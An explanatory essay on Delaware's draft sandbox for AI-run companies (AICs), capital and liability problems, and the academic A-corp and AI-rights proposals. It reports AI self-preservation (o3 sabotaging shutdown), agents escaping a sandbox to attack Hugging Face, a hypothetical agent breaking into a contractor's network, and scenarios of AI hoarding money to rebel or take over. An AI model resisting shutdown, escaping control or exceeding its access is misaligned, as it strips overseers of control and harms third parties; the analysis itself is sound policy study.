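AICs could operate only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state exempts participants from some of its rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have 24 months to complete its test. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would choose the participants. Participants could ask for exemptions from particular state laws, but not from criminal law, consumer protection law or claims for damages.

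An AIC could do business only with other organisations, not with individual consumers. Before each deal, it would have to tell the other side that the trial was temporary, that Delaware did not endorse it and that the AIC's owner had a liability shield. An official could order a participant's AIC to dissolve at once if the official had reasonable grounds to think the participant was breaking the law or harming the state's residents.

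The public would learn little about these decisions. The committee's members would have to keep participants' records confidential, and the committee would only have to publish a final report, though it might also publish interim ones. An unsuccessful applicant could not appeal to a court.

Under the draft, an AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, as defined in Delaware's corporation law. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion more broadly, as covering financial services, but the subcommittee has named financial technology among the fields it would like participants to work in.

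### A company too poor to pay

The missing figure for minimum capital matters. Suppose an AIC has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of harm, and a precaution that costs $100,000 a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, so the precaution is worth its cost.

It isn't worth it to an AIC with $1 million of capital, which cannot lose more than that. The AIC's own expected loss is 0.01 × $1 million = $10,000, a tenth of the price of the precaution. A manager that cares only about the AIC's money will skip it. For the precaution to pay, the AIC's capital *K* has to satisfy

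0.01 × *K* ≥ $100,000, which means that *K* ≥ $10 million.

| Capital | AIC's expected loss per year | Does the precaution pay for the AIC? | Harm that victims would bear after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | No | $49 million |
| $5 million | $50,000 | No | $45 million |
| $10 million | $100,000 | Just | None, because the precaution prevents the accident |
| $50 million | $500,000 | Yes | None, because the precaution prevents the accident |

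To have a reason to take a precaution, an AIC needs capital of at least the precaution's cost divided by the probability of the accident, so rare disasters are the hardest to deter. If the chance of the same accident were 0.1 per cent and the precaution cost $40,000, the precaution would still be worth taking, because the expected harm would be $50,000. But the AIC would have no reason to take it unless it had $40 million of capital.

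Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Human firms have it too, but a human manager may still take the precaution because she could go to prison, because the victims might be her neighbours, or because she does not want to lose a business that took her years to build. An AIC's owner could lose less, since the same software could run the next business, at least if the committee readmitted it.

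An owner can also make the problem worse by dividing up a business. An owner with ten equally risky projects and $100 million could put them all in one company, which would have a great deal to lose from any accident. If the owner put each project in its own AIC with $1 million, none of the ten AICs would have a reason to take the precaution. The draft requires a separate application for each project but does not limit how many AICs one owner may have.

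The draft has two provisions that might address this, both rather vague. One requires an AIC to have "sufficient capital" for its business. After a $50 million accident, a court might decide that $1 million had never been sufficient. The member would then lose its protection against claims that the AIC was its agent or tool, though the victims would still have to prove those claims.

The other is the member's duty to add money whenever the AIC stops being adequately capitalised, which the AIC's creditors can enforce. An AIC that owes $50 million and has $1 million is not adequately capitalised, so the draft, read literally, would make the member pay almost all of the debt. But another clause states that the AIC's debts are its own, and a court would have to reconcile the two.

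If the court enforced the top-up, a member with $30 million would have a good reason to insist on the precaution, because it and its AIC would together have $31 million to lose. Otherwise, the AIC would again weigh $100,000 against $10,000. The duty also depends on how much money the member has, and the member may itself be a limited liability company. Applicants would have to prove that they had adequate capital, but the draft doesn't give a figure for them either.

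Compulsory insurance would deal with the problem more directly. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would have to charge at least $500,000 a year if the AIC did not take the precaution, and much less if it did. The AIC would therefore save money by taking the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it had. Kargieman's proposal for Argentina included insurance, while Delaware's draft permits but does not require it.

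The people most exposed are those who never chose to deal with the AIC, such as someone whose water supply it contaminates. They get no warning, whereas a supplier who receives the required warnings can ask for payment in advance or refuse the deal. If the AIC went bankrupt, its annual tax of $1,000 would also have first priority, so Delaware would be paid before the victims.

### The case for the experiment and who gains from it

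John Nay, the founder of the company Norm Ai, and Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan in the Fortune magazine article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They start from a 2023 Science essay in which Nay and his co-authors argued that the laws of several states don't clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They think a ban would fail because AI agents would keep trading from abroad or through anonymous systems that no court can reach. A registered company would at least give victims a defendant with some money and a record of what it had done.

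The article's strongest point is that the alternative may be Bayern's LLC, which doesn't have to keep logs, hold a minimum amount of capital or warn the people it deals with. But a legislature worried about that could require every LLC to have a human who answers for it, and the article doesn't explain why Delaware couldn't do this for the companies it registers.

Nay also wrote *Law Informs Code*, which describes hypothetical companies for AI agents with verified human shareholders. The Delaware draft does not require this verification, since an AIC's member can be another company and the draft does not require disclosure of that company's owners.

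Delaware has a financial interest in the plan. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that a new kind of company would be a "huge benefit". The experiment itself would raise little, since even 10,000 AICs would pay only $10 million a year in annual tax, about half a per cent of what the state now collects from companies. Delaware would gain more if AI-run companies turned out to be common and it became their usual home, as it already is for large corporations. LoPucki expected this kind of competition for registrations to defeat any attempt at control.

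Norm Ai sells software that builds law and regulation into AI systems, so it could gain customers from a law that requires AI managers to obey detailed rules. It leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. The state would not tell WHYY whether it was paying the company, but Delaware Public Media later found that it had paid $10,000 for consulting in September. The chance to shape the rules of a new market is probably worth far more to the company.

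Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, also runs an AI consulting business with another member, Allan Kyle. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, and states need technical advice from people who know the industry. But the draft gives a lot of discretion to officials who will often rely on such advice, and it keeps much of the officials' work out of public view.

### Critics in Delaware and Congress

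John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer and the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive for companies to join the experiment. When the reporter asked whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant, he laughed and said "fair enough", but he did not think a company would actually do that. The draft does not rule it out, so the public would have to trust the committee to turn down such an application.

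Most of the criticism concerns the shield. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objects that the plan has no overall scheme for dealing with the harm AI-run companies could cause. State representative Frank Burns expects the shield to encourage people to use riskier models, and the calculation above gives the same result if capital requirements are low. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define who is liable, not to remove liability.

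The July attack on Hugging Face added another worry, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sealed computing environment, also called a sandbox. Callahan answers that Delaware's sandbox would be a set of legal rules, and that the difference is "like a firewall and a fire code". He says nobody suggests scrapping the fire code when a fire gets through a wall.

He is right that the two are different, but Delaware's version depends on the technical kind. Applicants must swear that they can shut down their AI agent, and an order to dissolve an AIC does little good if they can't. Weeks before the attack, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board but let the testing continue. An AIC's owner could make the same mistake and have fewer engineers to correct it.

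In late October James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, about the plan. He said it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", and asked for all of the administration's documents on the subject by 9 November. Meyer pointed out that an election was five days away and said he would wait for "the political winds" to die down.

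Comer will not chair the committee for much longer, because Democrats won the November elections and take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Burns, a Democrat, says that concern about AI is not partisan, so a new chair might continue the inquiry. He also warns that Congress could take company law away from the states altogether, which would cost Delaware far more than AICs could bring in.

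Delaware's lawmakers also return in January and are expected to consider the plan during the year. At the end of October, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the lawmakers.

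## The algorithmic corporation as a way to hold AI liable

Under Delaware's draft, a court could make an AI-run company pay for harm, but the software that runs it has no obvious reason to protect the company's money. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain how the software might come to have such a reason. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI agents run. Unlike other companies, it would act only through a secure digital certificate.

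### Two identity problems

The proposal starts with an invented case set in 2030. A woman's phone offers to speed up her home internet connection, and she accepts. Her AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on another company's model, while many cheaper agents examine nearby routers. The connection improves. Three months later the FBI arrives, because her house has been using a defence contractor's network, which some agent entered with a default password. Nobody claims the agent named in the logs, and the cheaper agents no longer exist.

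Arbel, Goldstein and Salib see two problems in assigning liability for what AI agents do. The first, thin identity, is connecting each act of an AI agent to a human who may have to answer for it. The second, thick identity, is dividing AI agents into lasting units, each with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever caused the harm.

Thin identity is not always enough, because punishing people does not always work. Suppose a Walmart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can punish only Walmart. The company might have screened its staff better, but the employee knew the plan and could easily have stopped. Someone who uses an AI agent is often in Walmart's position, because an agent that needs constant watching saves no work.

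Thick identity is harder, as an example with identical twins shows. Suppose the courts always blame Anna for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this won't deter her, so the law has to tell the twins apart. But if both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and pass her money to Betty, so the law has to punish both.

Copies of an AI model might resemble either pair. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. *How to Count AIs* treats this as a sign that some models care about their copies, though Palisade described the effect as a smaller one.

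### Keys, tokens and a public registry

An A-corp's owner gives the corporation's private key, a secret code for signing documents, to an AI manager. The manager can then issue tokens with narrower powers. One copy's token might let it read the router's settings but not change them, and another's might let it spend up to $100. Anyone who deals with an agent checks its signature against a public registry, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. They don't need to know whether they dealt with the same agent yesterday.

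The registry also lists the A-corp's owners, which solves the thin problem for everything an agent signs. An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside his job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not treat its agents as separate from it.

Many people would want to deal only with registered agents, but their preference would not protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and some buyers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib therefore think the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register, and require businesses to check that they have. LoPucki predicted that companies run by programs would move to whichever place regulated them least. *How to Count AIs* replies that a large country could still control access to its markets and to computing power.

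### Sorting agents by their goals

The registry alone does not address thick identity. For that, the proposal relies on every agent needing money and computing power, whatever its goals. If A-corps hold these resources, a manager has to be careful about sharing control of them.

Suppose an A-corp has $100,000 and its manager is considering giving another agent the full key. If their goals match, the help is worth $30,000. If not, the newcomer spends everything on its own projects. Where *p* is the probability that the goals match, sharing the key pays only if

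*p* × $30,000 > (1 − *p*) × $100,000, which means that *p* > 0.77.

A limited token might put only $1,000 at risk and bring in help worth $5,000, so it is worthwhile as long as *p* is above 0.17. Managers should therefore share full control only with agents whose goals they are fairly sure of, and hire others for small jobs. Similarly, the founders of a firm choose partners who share their vision but will employ almost any competent stock clerk.

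Even exact copies of an agent may not work well together. An agent that wants users to get help can trust its copies, but one that wants to do the helping itself would be competing with them. Different instructions also put copies in conflict, for example if one has to book a traveller a flight to Istanbul and another wants the same traveller to go to Copenhagen.

Managers will make mistakes. For example, if two agents with opposed goals both hold the full key, each will rush to spend the money before the other does, and the A-corp will soon be unable to pay for the computers that run it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, who call A-corps "markets for personal identity", expect most of the A-corps that survive such failures to behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

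This selection could be weak, since plenty of human firms survive for decades even though their managers and staff have always had goals of their own. It also favours consistent goals, whether or not they are good. Grace suggested that firms may be too incoherent to be very dangerous, so if A-corps became much more coherent than firms, they would look more like the single-minded systems in the usual argument for AI risk.

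### From the router to the penalty

Without A-corps, the contractor in the router case has several people to sue and a weak claim against each. The householder only tapped "Yes", and the surviving agents all report that they followed her instructions. Even if a court makes one of the developers pay, the agents lose nothing. The next assistant that gets the same request will behave differently only if its developer retrains it.

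Now suppose the householder's assistant manages an A-corp with $20,000, and the contractor spends $15,000 securing its network. One of the seventeen copies used its token to sign the change that sent her traffic through the contractor's network. Investigators trace the token to the manager's key and use the registry to identify the A-corp and its owner. The court orders the A-corp to pay $15,000.

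The householder loses most of her stake but owes nothing more, unless she was at fault herself or gave the A-corp too little capital. The manager has $5,000 left for computing power. It doesn't matter which copy made the mistake, because they all depended on the same account. A manager that wants to use that money therefore has a reason to check what its copies sign.

This works only if someone asked the agent for a signature. A shop would ask for one, but an agent could log in to a router with a default password without signing anything. If one of the cheaper agents did that, nothing would connect it to the A-corp. The law could forbid agents to act without credentials, but the contractor would still have to find out whose agent it was.

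The penalty also comes three months after the act. It can deter a manager that will still want money then, but not an agent whose only goal was a faster connection, because that agent already has what it wanted. A later fine would have cost nothing to an agent with little computing budget left, like the one that founded the Hugging Face attackers' message board.

The money belongs to the householder, who can withdraw it and close the A-corp. *How to Count AIs* concedes that owners may not want to pay for an AI's private goals. It suggests that a sensible owner would let a successful AI manager spend some of the money freely, as a kind of salary.

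### A game between humans and AI

The idea that AI should have something to lose comes from an earlier, more radical proposal by two of the three. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that advanced AI systems should themselves have the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. They aim to make a war between humans and AI less likely.

They model humans and AI as two players. Under current law an AI system is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own. The system has good reason to prevent this. Each side can ignore the other or attack it, and attacks by humans include shutting the AI down.

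| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Only the order of the payoffs matters. If the other side attacks, attacking gets 1,000 instead of 0. If the other side does nothing, attacking gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

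Suppose the law gives AI a right not to be deleted, but people may still make it work for them. If AI obeys, the payoffs might be 1,500 for AI and 3,500 for humans. AI would then get more by obeying than by fighting (1,000), and humans would get more by exploiting AI than by leaving it alone (3,000). Oddly, this peace depends on the exploitation, because AI would do better by attacking if people left it alone.

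This peace is also fragile. It holds only if AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. Humans could also revoke the right later, and AI would know that.

Salib and Goldstein prefer contracts because both sides gain from them. People might give an AI system computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Thousands of ordinary deals could make peace so valuable that neither side would want to break it. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

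A simple extension of the table shows how. Suppose that if both sides keep the peace, each can expect future trade worth *T* on top of its 3,000. Peace then beats a surprise attack if

3,000 + *T* > 5,000, which means that *T* > 2,000.

Trade worth 300 a year, with a 10 per cent chance each year that it ends, is worth 3,000 on average, which is enough to make peace an equilibrium. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. When *T* is 3,000, a side does better by keeping the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, but that threshold falls to 10 per cent when *T* is 11,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, which would make peace much easier to sustain.

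According to a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the same rights already reduce risk within economies and between states. The East India Company is a less comforting example because it fought at Plassey while its trade was still profitable. By then, the Mughal Empire had broken up and conquest had become much easier.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but would run a serious risk by trying. They expect this stage to last longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. If an hour of computing earns an AI system $1,000 in drug research, the system should pay a person $30 to do an hour's bookkeeping, even if the AI is the better bookkeeper. This depends on computing power staying scarce, because an AI that can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour will use the copy instead of hiring the person.

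Their argument also fits the A-corp imperfectly. An A-corp's owner can take its money at any time, so the AI that runs it has only her promise of a share. Doubts about such promises undermined the bare right not to be deleted.

### An agent that the law cannot reach

An AI system might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. An A-corp could help such a system by letting it build up money in the meantime. Christiano raised this worry about agents that save their earnings.

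Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that a system with such plans would look for money anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They also think that a copy that escaped onto the internet would be harmless without computing power, like DNA in a test tube, and that sellers would rather deal with a registered A-corp because a court would enforce the contract. Both answers depend on AI staying weaker than the state, which has to seize the money and punish sellers who deal with unregistered agents. The second also assumes that the copy has to buy its computing power. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another company's systems, and a copy that was skilled at hacking could run on machines it had not paid for.

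Another answer is that A-corps that profit from trade would help defend the legal order against one that rebelled. This could work even if the state were weak, provided the loyal A-corps were stronger than the rebels and did not join them. Salib and Goldstein's game, however, treats all AI as one player, on the grounds that copies of the first human-level system may share goals and act together. If so, there may be no independent A-corps to defend the legal order.

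The remaining answer is that A-corps give AI a lawful way to pursue its goals, which makes rebellion less attractive. This works only if peaceful trade is worth more to AI than whatever it could seize, which becomes less likely as AI gets stronger. The law professor Simon Chesterman argues more generally in *From Slaves to Synths?* that licences, liability and sanctions all assume the state can compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might foresee and block every attempt to restrain it.

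### If A-corps grow rich

Successful A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Humans would legally own them, but shareholders who can't understand what a company does have little control over it. This objection is stronger against Salib and Goldstein's earlier proposal, under which AI systems would own the wealth outright. They reply that such rights should, on balance, reduce the danger where they make any difference.

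Supporters of A-corps reply that AI will earn a great deal of money even without them, and that much of it may then go to a few developers. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Such a tax might do less damage than taxes on people, who may work less when they keep less of their pay. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let them grow only after they have earned trust.

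These remedies also require a state that is stronger than the A-corps and still accountable to voters. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that the state might lose that accountability well before any AI system could defeat it.

### Whether anyone can trace the decision

Chesterman's main objection applies even to weak AI. An investigator can trace a company's decisions to people, but an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its developers. He fears that legal personhood for AI would help people avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell the victim to collect from the car, but the car's liability would be "an empty formality" if it owned nothing.

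He also thinks businesses can manage without new legal persons. People already make contracts through software, and the law treats the software's mistakes as those of the person using it, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. In the near term, he would rather make AI systems easier to trace, impose strict duties of supervision and require financial security against harm.

The A-corp meets part of this objection. It has a named human owner and some money, and its signatures record which agent authorised what, but not why. If a manager signs a ruinous contract, the registry identifies the owner, but she may understand the decision no better than the victim does. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept this, but claim that an agent that responds to costs will respond to fines even if nobody can explain its reasoning. This is true only while the state can collect the fines.

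The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since *From Slaves to Synths?* allows corporate structures for AI if any limit on liability is transparent. They differ mainly over harm that the owner could not have prevented. *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps and partly because making an owner pay for such harm deters nothing.

The second reason leaves out the owner's choice of whether to use the agent at all. Suppose an agent earns its owner $40 a day and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of doing $1 million of damage, however closely she supervises it. The expected harm is $100 a day, so nobody should use it. An owner who had to pay for all the damage would switch it off, but if she has only $1,000 in an A-corp, she expects to lose 10 cents a day and keeps it running. The financial security that Chesterman recommends would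 lead her to switch it off if it covered the full $1 million.
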